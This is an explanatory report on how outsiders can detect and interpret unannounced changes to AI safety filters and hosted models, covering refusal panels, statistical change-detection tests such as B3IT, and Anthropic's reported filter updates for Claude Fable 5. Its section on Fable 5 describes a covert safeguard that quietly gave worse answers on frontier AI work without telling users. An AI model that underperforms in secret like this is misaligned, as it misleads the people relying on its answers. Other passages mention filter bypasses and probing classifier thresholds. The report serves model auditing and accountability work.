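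A public panel can also be gamed. Dai and colleagues publish their pages, so a company could train its model or filter to handle those pages well without improving how it handles similar ones. This might also happen by accident if the panel ended up in the training data. Nothing in the results suggests that OpenAI or DeepSeek did this, but the results alone couldn't rule it out.

A tester can guard against both problems by regularly adding new prompts, chosen by the same rules as the old ones, and running both sets together for a while, as statisticians do when they update the basket of goods in a price index. Suppose the model refuses 3% of the old set and 4% of the new one in the same week. The extra percentage point comes from the prompts, so the tester can allow for it when joining the two records. It also helps to keep some prompts unpublished. If the refusal rate later falls only on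 the published ones, the provider may have trained on them. However, the provider still receives every prompt the tester sends, including the unpublished ones.

Sending each prompt several times is the most expensive safeguard. One run of AI Watchman cost about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly runs would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and that repeating every prompt to measure variation could multiply this by a hundred. Repeating only a sample would be cheaper. Sending 200 of the pages 20 times each takes 4,000 requests, about as many as one ordinary run.

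### Regression sets kept by developers

Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own reason to keep such records. They can maintain a regression set, a collection of prompts and checks they rerun to find out whether anything has stopped working. Chishti and colleagues recommend writing down what the product requires, grouping the prompts by type of risk and rejecting any update that fails the checks. A company that makes a biology tutor might require that the filter block no more than 1% of its syllabus questions.

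Chishti and colleagues tried this on a small scale with 25 programming prompts, sending each one by hand to seven Claude models three to five times. In one finding relevant to partial refusals, three of the models returned an empty result because of security concerns when asked for data in JSON, a standard format that programs can read, while the older Claude Haiku 3.5 supplied the data. An empty result can be valid JSON, so a test that checked only the format would have passed it.

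They also report that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they interpret as a sign of an unannounced change. This is thin evidence, because identical prompts in the same study sometimes passed on one try and failed on another, so one new failure could easily be chance.

Chishti and colleagues set their pass marks by intuition and warn that strict ones may cause false alarms. Even with only 25 prompts, each run five times, a 1% chance of a random formatting error in each reply means a 72% chance of at least one error. Requiring perfect formatting would then block most updates, including harmless ones.

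A regression set can be more useful to a developer than a public tracker because it contains the product's actual requests and system prompt. The developer can also keep it private, which makes gaming less likely. But outsiders usually can't see the results, and a set built for one product may miss a change that affects other products.

### Complaints and app ratings

When no one has kept a record of refusals, people often rely on users' complaints, which some researchers now collect systematically. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) sorts posts from a large Reddit forum by subject, including "perception of recent drops in quality", and gives a timeline of changes to ChatGPT. Such a collection can show when dissatisfaction rose, but the users who complained didn't send the same prompts before and after that time.

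Complaints about Google's Gemini app in August 2026 illustrate the difficulty. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) blamed an update from around 26 August for blocking harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. As evidence, it cited forum posts and a fall in the app's Play Store rating from 4.66 to 3.86 stars, figures it attributed to the app-tracking site MWM.

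The fall from 4.66 to 3.86 can't be in the app's overall rating. In July, AppGoblin's *Google Gemini* listed 40.7 million ratings for the Android app, with about 646,000 new ones a week. Lowering the average that far would take over 11 million one-star ratings, which is more than four months of new ratings at that rate. The 3.86 must be an average of recent reviews only, which come from people who felt strongly enough to write one that week.

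Other details are also doubtful. The article gives the update's version number in the format that Tech Dev Notes' *Google Gemini* lists for the iPhone app, but Tech Dev Notes shows a different format for the Play Store (Android) app. The article also dates one of its main sources, a user's test report, to both 9 August and 9 September, although the article was published on 8 September.

Even a correct figure wouldn't show that the filter caused the fall in Gemini's rating. After an earlier update in 2026, MWM reported an almost identical fall, from 3.66 to 2.87, and attributed it to functional problems. Reviewers of that version complained about poor support for Arabic text, and a Reddit user said Gemini had invented a list of cars for sale.

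The same complaint also recurs from version to version. *Gemini 2.5 pro bc this is getting too far*, a post on Google's developer forum, complained that the older model's filtering had become "so hypersensitive" that it blocked harmless stories. *Urgent Feedback* made much the same complaint to Google about a preview of Gemini Pro. Google may have tightened the filter each time. But Narayanan and Kapoor describe another explanation, offered by sceptics of the 2023 complaints about GPT-4, that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations the more they use it. If so, users would keep complaining even if the filter never changed.

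The number of complaints means little without the number of users. AppGoblin estimates that 257 million people use Gemini's Android app each month. If one in a million of them posted about a false positive, there would be 257 posts, enough to fill a long forum thread.

A single complaint is more useful if it includes something others can check. NDTV Profit reported that users of Claude Fable 5 posted screenshots in July 2026 of the product's notice that its safeguards had flagged the message and were "intentionally broad right now". The notice confirms that the filter acted and that Anthropic expected such blocks. The user of Gemini 2.5 Pro likewise quoted an error message that attributed the missing text to filtering, which is better evidence of a block than a description of an unhelpful reply.

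A report of a refusal is also more useful if the person tried again. In Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026), a fiction writer describes how Claude refused to help with a story in which aliens deliver documents that cast doubt on religious history. When the writer sent the same prompts in a new conversation, Claude agreed. Getting both responses so close together suggests ordinary variation, although the article presents the refusal as part of a decline over several weeks. The article's reader poll on whether Claude was "pushing back harder" received 631 votes, but that wording invites people who think so to vote. A tester could learn more by adding the story idea to a panel of prompts and sending it several times in every later run.

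## Detecting that the system changed, and finding which part

If ChatGPT starts refusing a question it used to answer, OpenAI may have changed the safety filter, the main model, the system prompt or the servers. A record of refusals shows that the answers changed but not which of these caused it. Researchers have built tests that look for any change in a model's output, even one that doesn't affect refusals. Combining such a test with a panel can help a tester find which part changed.

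Many of these tests were first designed to detect fraud, because a provider could save money by secretly replacing the model customers pay for with a cheaper one. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this from a less obvious problem, in which an endpoint (a particular model as one provider serves it) behaves differently from the month before, but the provider still considers it the same model. A company causes this problem when it retunes a filter and keeps the model's name.

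### Comparing two sets of answers

The most direct test compares answers from two dates. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a method for doing this. Suppose a tester asks "What is protein?" ten times in June and ten times in July. Software measures how much each pair of answers differs, character by character. If a June answer and a July answer usually differ more than two answers from the same month, the model may have changed. To allow for chance, the software randomly splits the 20 answers into two groups of ten, repeats this hundreds of times, and counts how often the random groups differ as much as the June and July groups.

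This test needs only ordinary text, so it works on almost any API, but small differences in formatting can make it report a difference. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried it on a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. It reported a difference in every trial because a space was missing at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, it reported a difference in 21% of trials.

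The method can also miss real changes. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues tested whether it could detect quantization, the practice of storing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) less precisely to reduce computing costs. For smaller models, it detected fewer than 20% of cases and usually about 5%, which is the expected false alarm rate. They also found large differences between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, because hosts run models with different software.

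### Tracking probabilities instead of words

For each token, some APIs return the leading candidates and their log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour, requested one token of output and recorded these values. The values vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests with averages over the next 24.

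In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, in which the model learns from one example. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. However, only 164 of the 710 endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also restrict access. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

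The hourly checks found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the 189 endpoints, and none on OpenAI's 19. When the researchers asked providers about some of the earlier ones, Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. One suspected change, at the host Chutes, was probably trivial, because the probabilities had stayed the same and only the text that the software assigned to each token had changed. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and the researchers couldn't tell which had changed without the providers' help.

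### Tests that need a copy of the model

Other tests compare an endpoint with a trusted copy of the model on the tester's own computer. In the rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues, the tester sends each of 100 prompts to the API once and to the local copy 100 times. Software scores every answer by how unusual its words are for the local model, then ranks the API's answer against the 100 local answers to the same prompt. If the models are the same, the API's ranks should be spread evenly. If 40 of the 100 API answers ranked among the ten most unusual for their prompts, the endpoint would almost certainly be running something different.

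This test reliably detected hidden system prompts that encouraged harmful answers, and it detected fine-tuning on 500 examples after one pass through them. It couldn't reliably detect mild quantization in two of three models. Because the test uses ordinary chat messages, a dishonest provider would find it hard to recognise the test requests and send only those to the genuine model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers complicate this test, because they choose their own temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repetition. For each answer, the software calculates

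z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

where surprise measures how improbable the answer's words are for the claimed model. It then picks the temperature at which the z scores of the whole batch average zero. This removes most of the effect of a provider's settings, which tend to shift all the answers together. Answers from a different model still stand out individually, so the software counts those with a z above 3. It compares the count with a limit based on 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups.

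With 200 requests, the test had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints where no model had been substituted. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It almost never did in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, served by its developer.

A safety filter with a fallback also sends some requests to a weaker model, so a test like this could in principle reveal an unannounced fallback, but only if the prompts cover subjects that trigger the filter. Neither of the tests that need a local copy would work on OpenAI's or Anthropic's flagship models, because the companies don't publish the weights.

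| Method | Access needed | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, with several answers per prompt | Larger changes in wording, including formatting |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | Very small changes to the model or servers |
| Rank-based test | Text and the model's weights | Hidden system prompts, fine-tuning, a different model, some quantization |
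| API-TAIL | Text and the model's weights | A different model answering some of the requests |

### How a tie between two words reveals a change

Chauvin and colleagues designed a method called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs neither weights nor log probabilities. A border input is a prompt for which two or more words tie as the most likely start of the answer. At temperature zero, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same word every time, but on a border input the first word varies among the tied words.

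Two words can have exactly the same score because computers round their numbers. The small variations in server calculations described earlier then determine which word the model outputs on a given try.

A small change to the model is enough to break the tie. If two words have scores z₁ and z₂, the odds of the first against the second at temperature T are

e^((z₁ − z₂)/T)

Suppose the two words have equal scores and an update raises the first word's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first word's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%. Detecting that change would take over 600,000 tries in each period, by the sample-size formula given earlier for comparing two block rates. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds become about 22,000 to 1 in favor of the first word. An endpoint that used to return each word about half the time now returns the first almost every time, which a tester can see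 after a few tries.

The same update would have no visible effect on most other prompts. If one word leads by 2 points, the model still always chooses it at a low temperature after a change of 0.01. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, even the best possible test for a small change becomes useless on a prompt where one word clearly scores highest. On a border input, the same change becomes increasingly easy to detect, unless it leaves the tied scores exactly equal, which is very unlikely.

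### Searching for border inputs and checking them

The tester first sends many very short prompts, most of them a single token, three times each at temperature zero. Any prompt that gets more than one first word is a border input. If two first words are equally likely, three tries will show both 75% of the time. If one prompt in a hundred is a border input, the tester needs about 400 requests to find each one. The tester then sends each border input another 50 times to record which words appear and how often.

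To check for a change, the tester sends the border inputs again. In the simplest version of the test, the tester raises an alarm if a word appears in one period but not in the other. Suppose two words tie, and the tester makes ten tries in each period. There are two ways to go wrong:

- The model hasn't changed, but one set of ten tries happens to contain only one of the words. The chance is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%, for each set, so the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.4%.
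- The model has changed and now always gives the same word, but the first ten tries happened to contain only that word too. The chance of missing the change in this way is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

The two error rates add up to at most 0.5%. Chauvin and colleagues also prove that no test with this many tries could get the total below about 0.05%. More tied words require more tries. With five tied words, a set of ten tries would miss at least one almost half the time, so the simple test would often raise false alarms.

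Three tries are too few to reliably show even two equally likely words, because all three give the same word 25% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues wanted to use only three tries per check to save money, so they measured how far the mix of words had moved from the mix in the original 50 tries and averaged this over five border inputs.

### Results of B3IT

Chauvin and colleagues first tested B3IT on nine open models that they had altered by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. They report AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher score on the test than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Model Equality Testing had an AUC of 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. When a model had been fine-tuned for only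 one step, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

They then looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 102. They searched only cheap endpoints, so the success rate may differ on expensive flagship models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning (the text it writes before its answer), because the first word the model wrote wasn't visible. That could be a serious obstacle, since companies often hide the reasoning of their best models.

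In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. To rule out brief disturbances, they counted a change only if the average difference stayed below a limit for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. The host Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. Two more changes, on a DeepSeek model at other hosts, may be related to a similar redirection.

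The confirmed case shows that B3IT works outside the laboratory, but that case was a switch to an entirely different model, which is easy to detect. The evidence that B3IT can detect subtle changes comes from the laboratory tests. The five changes with no link to a changelog could be new models or new hardware.

The tester also has to search for new border inputs after a successful detection, because the words no longer tie. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes using a fixed set of ordinary prompts instead, which the tester can use on every endpoint and reuse after a change.

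### Why these tests can miss a retuned filter

None of these studies tested whether a method could detect a retuned safety filter. The way filters work suggests that most of the methods would fail. Even a strict biology classifier should not trigger on the letter "x", so the main model's answer would reach the tester unaltered. When Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on 6 August, someone running B3IT would probably have seen no change, even if hundreds of biology questions had gone from blocked to answered that day.

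The tests can also raise an alarm when the filter hasn't changed. If Anthropic moved Fable to different chips or edited its system prompt, the words Fable returns for the border inputs might change even though the filter was just as strict. A tester who blamed the filter for every alarm would sometimes wrongly accuse Anthropic of retuning it.

The tests could still help in two situations. First, a company may change refusals by training the main model to decline more or fewer requests. That changes the model's weights, so B3IT should detect it. Second, some companies sell access to a classifier as a separate product. Chauvin and colleagues monitored one such classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, which writes its verdict as text, and found dozens of border inputs for it. They don't report which words tied, but if the words were "safe" and "unsafe", these inputs were right at the classifier's threshold.

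### Border inputs for a filter

A similar idea might work for a filter that outsiders can't reach directly. Its border inputs would be harmless questions that score so close to the threshold that the filter blocks some tries and allows others. Suppose the threshold is 0.50, and a question about viruses scores 0.50 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The filter then blocks it about half the time. If the company raises the threshold to 0.51, the filter blocks the question only about 2% of the time. With ten tries in each period, the tester might see five blocks before the change and none after it, a difference with a p-value of about 0.03.

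To find such questions, the tester could send a few hundred harmless ones on the filter's subject three times each, keep those with mixed verdicts, and send them again to get an unbiased baseline. In three tries, a question with a block probability of 0.5 will get mixed verdicts 75% of the time, and one with a block probability of 0.1 will get them 27% of the time.

It's uncertain how well this would work. B3IT is so sensitive because the tester can set the temperature close to zero, which turns a tiny difference in scores into a completely different output. Customers can't do this with a filter's classifier. If the score for the same text hardly varies, very few questions will get mixed verdicts, and they will be hard to find. If it varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.05, there will be many such questions, but raising the threshold to 0.51 will only lower their chance of being blocked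 from 50% to 42%.

Retraining the classifier may also raise the scores of some questions and lower those of others. A few border inputs could then show that something had changed, but the tester would need dozens on different topics to find out whether the filter had become stricter overall.

Someone who searches for a filter's threshold can also look like an attacker, even if every question is harmless. The provider might then restrict the account, which could itself change the verdicts. Testers don't need to search for the threshold if the provider returns the classifier's scores, as Google can for four kinds of content. They could follow the score of a single prompt, much as researchers follow log probabilities, and notice a fall from, for example, 0.72 to 0.65 even if the verdict stayed the same.

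### Working out which part changed

A tester who runs both a panel and B3IT can combine the results:

| Verdicts on the panel | Words on border inputs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No change large enough to detect |
| Same | Different | A new model version, system prompt or server set-up that doesn't affect these verdicts |
| Different | Same | A retuned filter |
| Different | Different | A changed model or system prompt, possibly with a retuned filter as well |

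A result of "different" and "same" doesn't prove that the company retuned the filter. For example, the provider may have restricted the tester's account. Further comparisons can narrow the possibilities.

The tester can send the same panel of questions through two routes. Anthropic's August update reached its own apps and API before the cloud hosts, creating a natural experiment. Suppose 100 biology questions produced 60 blocks on each route in July. If blocks fell to 20 on Anthropic's API in August but only to 57 on a cloud host, the cause must be something that differed between the two routes, since an error in the tester's scoring would have affected both. If blocks on the cloud host then fell to about 20 when the update arrived there, that would be very strong evidence that the new classifier caused the drop.

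Comparing surfaces can also reveal a changed system prompt. Three times in 2025, someone deployed a modified system prompt to the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, xAI blamed two of these changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update. If the API didn't receive the same system prompt, a tester who used both could have seen that only the version on X had changed.

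A difference between surfaces can have a harmless technical cause, though. Chauvin and colleagues found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API, but none in almost 15,000 requests through Amazon. Amazon may have been serving the same model on hardware whose calculations vary less. Testers therefore need a baseline for each surface and should look for a change in the gap between them. Gateways such as OpenRouter complicate the comparison because they can send requests for one model to different hosts. *KBF* (2026), a study of 16 commercial endpoints, used one chosen host for each reference measurement and turned off automatic rerouting.

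**Snapshots and aliases.** If the provider offers both a dated snapshot and an alias, the tester can run the panel on each. If only the alias changes, the provider has probably pointed it to a newer snapshot. If both change on the same day, the cause is more likely something they share, such as a filter or the servers. B3IT can help distinguish a filter change from a server change, because a server change is less likely if the words the snapshot returns for its border inputs stay the same.

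**The moderation endpoint and the chat model.** If OpenAI's moderation endpoint starts flagging more of the panel on the same day that ChatGPT starts blocking more of it, OpenAI may have updated a classifier that both use. If the endpoint's results stay the same, as they did when AI Watchman recorded more refusals from GPT-4.1, the filter around the chat model may still have changed, because OpenAI may use a different classifier there.

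**Error codes and worded refusals.** On an API, the tester should count filter blocks separately from the main model's worded refusals. The tester should also turn off fallbacks so that a second model's refusals aren't counted. The two counts still affect each other, because the model never answers a request that the input classifier has stopped.

Suppose the filter blocks 40 of 100 questions in June, and the model declines six of the other 60. In July, a looser filter blocks only 20 of the same 100. The model declines the same six, plus ten of the 20 questions that now reach it. Its written refusals have risen from six to 16, although the model has not changed. To avoid mistaking this for a change in the model, the tester should compare only the 60 questions that reached it in both months.

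The timing of a block also helps identify which classifier triggered. If the block comes partway through an answer, it must have been the output classifier. If it comes before any text appears, it could have been either. The tester can then repeat the question with an instruction to reply only "OK". If the filter still blocks it every time, the input classifier is the likely cause, because an answer of "OK" gives the output classifier almost nothing to flag.

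### Gradual rollouts and differences between accounts

Companies often release software to a small share of users first. If a provider gives a new filter to 10% of accounts, a tester with one account has a 90% chance of missing it. Five testers with one account each still have a 59% chance of all missing it. They would need 22 accounts for a 90% chance that at least one has the new filter.

Suppose the provider instead applies the new filter to a random 10% of requests. If the old filter blocks a question 80% of the time and the new one 20%, the block probability would fall from 80% to 74% for every account. By the formula for two block rates, a tester would need about 770 tries in each period to detect this. The drop would be much easier to detect if it grew over several weeks as the provider raised the new filter's share of requests.

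An account's history can also affect refusals. If a tester sends hundreds of questions about viruses, OpenAI could flag them as a potentially high-risk user, and Astra refuses such users more readily. The tester would then see more refusals on the panel even though OpenAI hadn't changed anything for other users. To check for this, a colleague could send a small part of the panel from an account with no such history. If refusals rise only on the main account, the testing itself may be the cause.

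The number of accounts also limits how far the tester can generalize. A thousand prompts from one account can show very precisely what happened to that account, but they provide little evidence about how many other accounts received the same filter.

### Fable 5's hidden weakening

The methods described so far depend on a visible block or a change from an earlier baseline. Anthropic's short-lived safeguard, which covertly gave worse answers on frontier AI development, provided neither. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed the safeguard at Fable's launch in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, its report on the model's safety. The safeguard covered topics such as building the infrastructure to train large models, and Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

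The company argued that the restriction avoided helping the developers most willing to break its terms. Secrecy may also have made the restriction harder to get around, because a developer who got a mediocre answer instead of a visible block wouldn't know to reword the request and try again.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models for his work "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic would use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, increasing the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out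 that medical researchers would get worse help with the AI part of their projects.

The next day, Anthropic apologised, told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. That would address Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's or Ball's, because competitors still couldn't use Fable for work that Anthropic can do with it. Neyshabur's medical researchers would benefit somewhat, since they could at least tell when to use a different tool.

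The secrecy also made false positives worse. A student who gets a fallback on "What is protein?" knows that something went wrong and can complain or try again. Someone whose ordinary programming question resembled frontier AI work would have received a poor answer with no explanation, and might have relied on that answer.

An outsider would have had great difficulty finding the safeguard if Anthropic hadn't disclosed it. It didn't return an error code, change the model name or produce refusals that a tester could count. B3IT's one-token prompts wouldn't have triggered it. Because the safeguard arrived with the model, testers also had no earlier version of Fable for comparison. A tester who sent typical requests would have needed about 10,000 for a 95% chance of including even one affected request, and wouldn't have known which one it was.

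A tester who already suspected a change could have compared Fable with the older Claude Opus 4.8 on ordinary programming tasks and on tasks in frontier AI development. An Anthropic executive had told Goldman that Fable scored 10 to 20 points higher than earlier models. Suppose Fable solved 70% of the ordinary tasks and Opus 55%, but both solved 55% of the AI development tasks. The missing 15-point lead would be suspicious. By a calculation like the earlier ones, the tester would need about 330 tasks of each kind to detect the missing lead reliably, or fewer if the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even then, Fable might have improved less at AI development.

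To check for that, the tester could have described the same technical problem in two ways, such as asking how to divide a large calculation among 1,000 chips, once for training a language model and once for a weather forecast. If experts who didn't know which version they were reading consistently rated the language-model answers lower, a hidden safeguard would be a more likely explanation. The two problems would need to be equally difficult, which is hard to guarantee.

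Once Anthropic's change of policy made the fallback visible, anyone who had saved Fable's answers from launch day could resend the same prompts. If Anthropic hadn't also changed the classifier, the prompts that now produced a notice would probably be the ones whose answers it had weakened. The tester could then compare the saved answers with answers from Opus 4.8, and check whether the answers to those prompts did worse in the comparison than the rest.

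## Judging whether a retuned filter is better

A tester who has traced a change to the safety filter still doesn't know whether the filter improved. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an update to Claude Fable 5 had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. A company could get that result by making its filter more accurate or just less strict, and a student with a biology question couldn't tell which it had done.

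### Three ways to block less

Retuning a filter means changing its threshold, its training or its written policy. Each can reduce the number of blocks.

If the company raises the threshold, the classifier gives every request the same score as before, but the filter acts only on higher scores. "What is protein?" now passes, but a disguised request for help making a pathogen more contagious might pass too.

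If the company retrains the classifier well, the scores for harmless and harmful requests move further apart, so the filter allows the protein question and blocks the disguised request.

If the company narrows its written policy, the filter will block fewer requests even if it is no more accurate. Suppose the old policy forbade every question about viruses and the new one forbids only questions about altering them. The blocks that disappear were correct under the old policy. Users may well be better off, but that depends on whether the new policy is wiser, not on the filter's accuracy.

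### The same 85% from two different filters

Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 for harmless requests and 4 for harmful ones. Blocking every request that scores above 1.64 would then block 5% of harmless requests and let through 0.9% of harmful ones.

The company wants to block only 0.75% of harmless requests, which is an 85% cut. If it raises the threshold to 2.43 and changes nothing else, the threshold is only 1.57 below the average harmful request, down from 2.36, and the filter misses 5.8% of harmful requests, up from 0.9%. If the company instead retrains the classifier so that the two averages are 4.79 apart, the threshold of 2.43 is again 2.36 below the harmful average, and the filter still misses 0.9% of harmful requests.

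| | Old filter | Higher threshold only | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 5% | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| Harmful requests missed | 0.9% | 5.8% | 0.9% |

An outsider who tests only harmless prompts sees the first row, which is the same for both new filters.

Someone who knows both error rates can work out the distance between the curves:

d = z(1 − share of harmless requests blocked) + z(1 − share of harmful requests missed)

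Here z(q) is the number of standard deviations above the average of the point that has a share q of the curve below it. The old filter has d = 1.64 + 2.36 = 4. With the higher threshold, d = 2.43 + 1.57, which is still 4, and with the better classifier it is 4.79. Real scores may not follow two bell curves of equal width, so d is only a guide.

Raising the threshold can still be reasonable. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, the higher threshold spares about 42,500 harmless requests and misses about five more harmful ones, or one for every 8,600 harmless requests spared. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the missed requests could do. A new filter is better regardless of how the two kinds of error are weighed only if it makes one rarer without making the other more common.

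### What harmless prompts can still reveal

Raising a filter's threshold can't make it consistently block a prompt that it always allowed before. If the block rate on a panel falls from 40% to 10%, but the filter now reliably blocks six questions that it used to allow, the company must have done more than raise the threshold. It has probably retrained the classifier, and the new one may be worse at recognising harmful requests.

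A narrower policy often changes how much the filter blocks in some topics but not others. If every question about blood tests now passes while the filter blocks virology questions as often as before, the company has probably rewritten its rules. Retraining on better examples of medical questions could produce the same pattern, so the tester should also check whether the published policy has changed.

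The most informative prompts may be harmless ones that the policy still forbids, such as an exercise from a beginners' hacking course or a textbook question on toxicology. Suppose their average score in the example is 3. The old filter blocks 91% of them. Raising the threshold to 2.43 reduces this to 72%, but if retraining raises their scores as much as those of harmful requests, the share blocked stays at 91%. About 60 such prompts in each period would usually be enough to detect the drop to 72%. This would still be indirect evidence, since the classifier may score a textbook exercise differently from a real attempt to do harm.

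### Anthropic's figures for Fable

Anthropic has announced at least four changes to Fable's filter since the launch in June 2026, and the figures it gave count different things:

| Change | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| July, cybersecurity | Over 99% blocked | Uses of one reported bypass |
| August, biology | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks |
| September, cybersecurity (Fable 5.1) | About 60% fewer | Interventions per session in Claude Code |
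| November, all subjects (Fable 5.2) | About 55% fewer | Blocks in early tests of three products |

None of the four figures measures how often the filter misses harmful requests in general. The last three are also relative figures with no starting rate, so a 60% fall could mean a drop from 5% of sessions to 2%, or from 0.05% to 0.02%.

### July: a closed bypass and more blocked debugging

After Amazon's researchers got past the original classifier, Anthropic trained a new one. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

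The company doesn't report how many times it tried the technique. If it made 100 attempts and blocked them all, the true block rate could still be as low as about 97%. It would need to block about 300 out of 300 to be confident that the rate is at least 99%. It also doesn't say how much the attempts differed. An attacker who finds that one version no longer works will try another, so the result for close variations matters more than for the original.

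Anthropic also gives no figure for how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*, an article on the news site it-daily, collected complaints from users. In one case, Fable switched to a weaker model when asked to scan source code for unused lines. Developers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to have particular trouble, as did people whose files contained words such as "unsafe" or "hook". Both are common programming terms. In Rust, "unsafe" marks code that the compiler can't fully check for memory errors. The complaints suggest what to test, but they leave out similar tasks that the classifier didn't flag.

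A written policy that Anthropic published after the relaunch would be a good basis for a panel. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning systems that anyone can reach
- **Benign use**, such as debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, analysing logs and installing patches

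Anthropic doesn't intend to block requests in the benign group and says any blocks there are probably false positives. A tester could send a few hundred tasks from that group, including pairs that are identical except for a word such as "unsafe", and compare the results with the June filter's. Blocks in the low-risk group need a separate count because people could disagree about whether they are errors. Anthropic expects to allow many of those requests but still deliberately blocks "a large fraction" of them as part of its safety margin.

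To make the comparison, the tester would need results from June, when the public had only about three days to test the original cybersecurity filter before Anthropic suspended Fable.

### CAISI tested both filters

One outside body that has tested the filters is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Department of Commerce that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

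That sentence is Anthropic's, and it describes both sets of safeguards together, so it doesn't establish that the new set is better. It includes no error rates, number of attempts or description of the test, and it doesn't mention harmless requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* made the claim slightly stronger, reporting that CAISI had tested the new safeguards and "described them as" extraordinarily strong. The article left out the old safeguards and presented CAISI's agreement with Anthropic as CAISI's own description.

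UK AISI's earlier work can't provide the missing comparison. The institute tested the launch version of Fable and got partly past its safeguards, but it described its results as interim and the testing window as compressed in a statement quoted by SC Media. It warned that the time and effort its testers needed were "not a measure of the relative robustness" of the safeguards.

Both institutes have had the access needed for a proper comparison. Anthropic gave them several successive versions of its classifiers for the older models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and their testers found vulnerabilities before and after release. If an institute had two versions at the same time, it could send both the same set of forbidden requests and the same set of harmless ones. It could then publish the percentage of each set that each version blocked, without revealing the prompts.

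### August: three changes at once

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution, its written rules, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. A diagram in the announcement shows the boundary between allowed and blocked requests moving towards the riskier end. The update therefore combined a narrower policy, a retrained classifier and possibly a higher threshold, and the 85% figure doesn't separate their effects.

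The figure's denominator is also uncertain. In August, Anthropic described an 85% fall in biology-related fallbacks across its products, which would include correct ones. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* said the same update made the filter fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

These would usually be different numbers. Suppose there were 1,000 fallbacks before the update, 800 on elementary or medical questions and 200 on research requests that the new policy still forbids. An 85% cut in the first group leaves 120 fallbacks. If the filter still blocks all 200 research requests, 320 fallbacks remain, a fall of only 68%. Both descriptions can be right if nearly all the original fallbacks were on elementary or medical questions, or if the filter also stopped blocking most of the rest. Anthropic may also have restated one measurement loosely.

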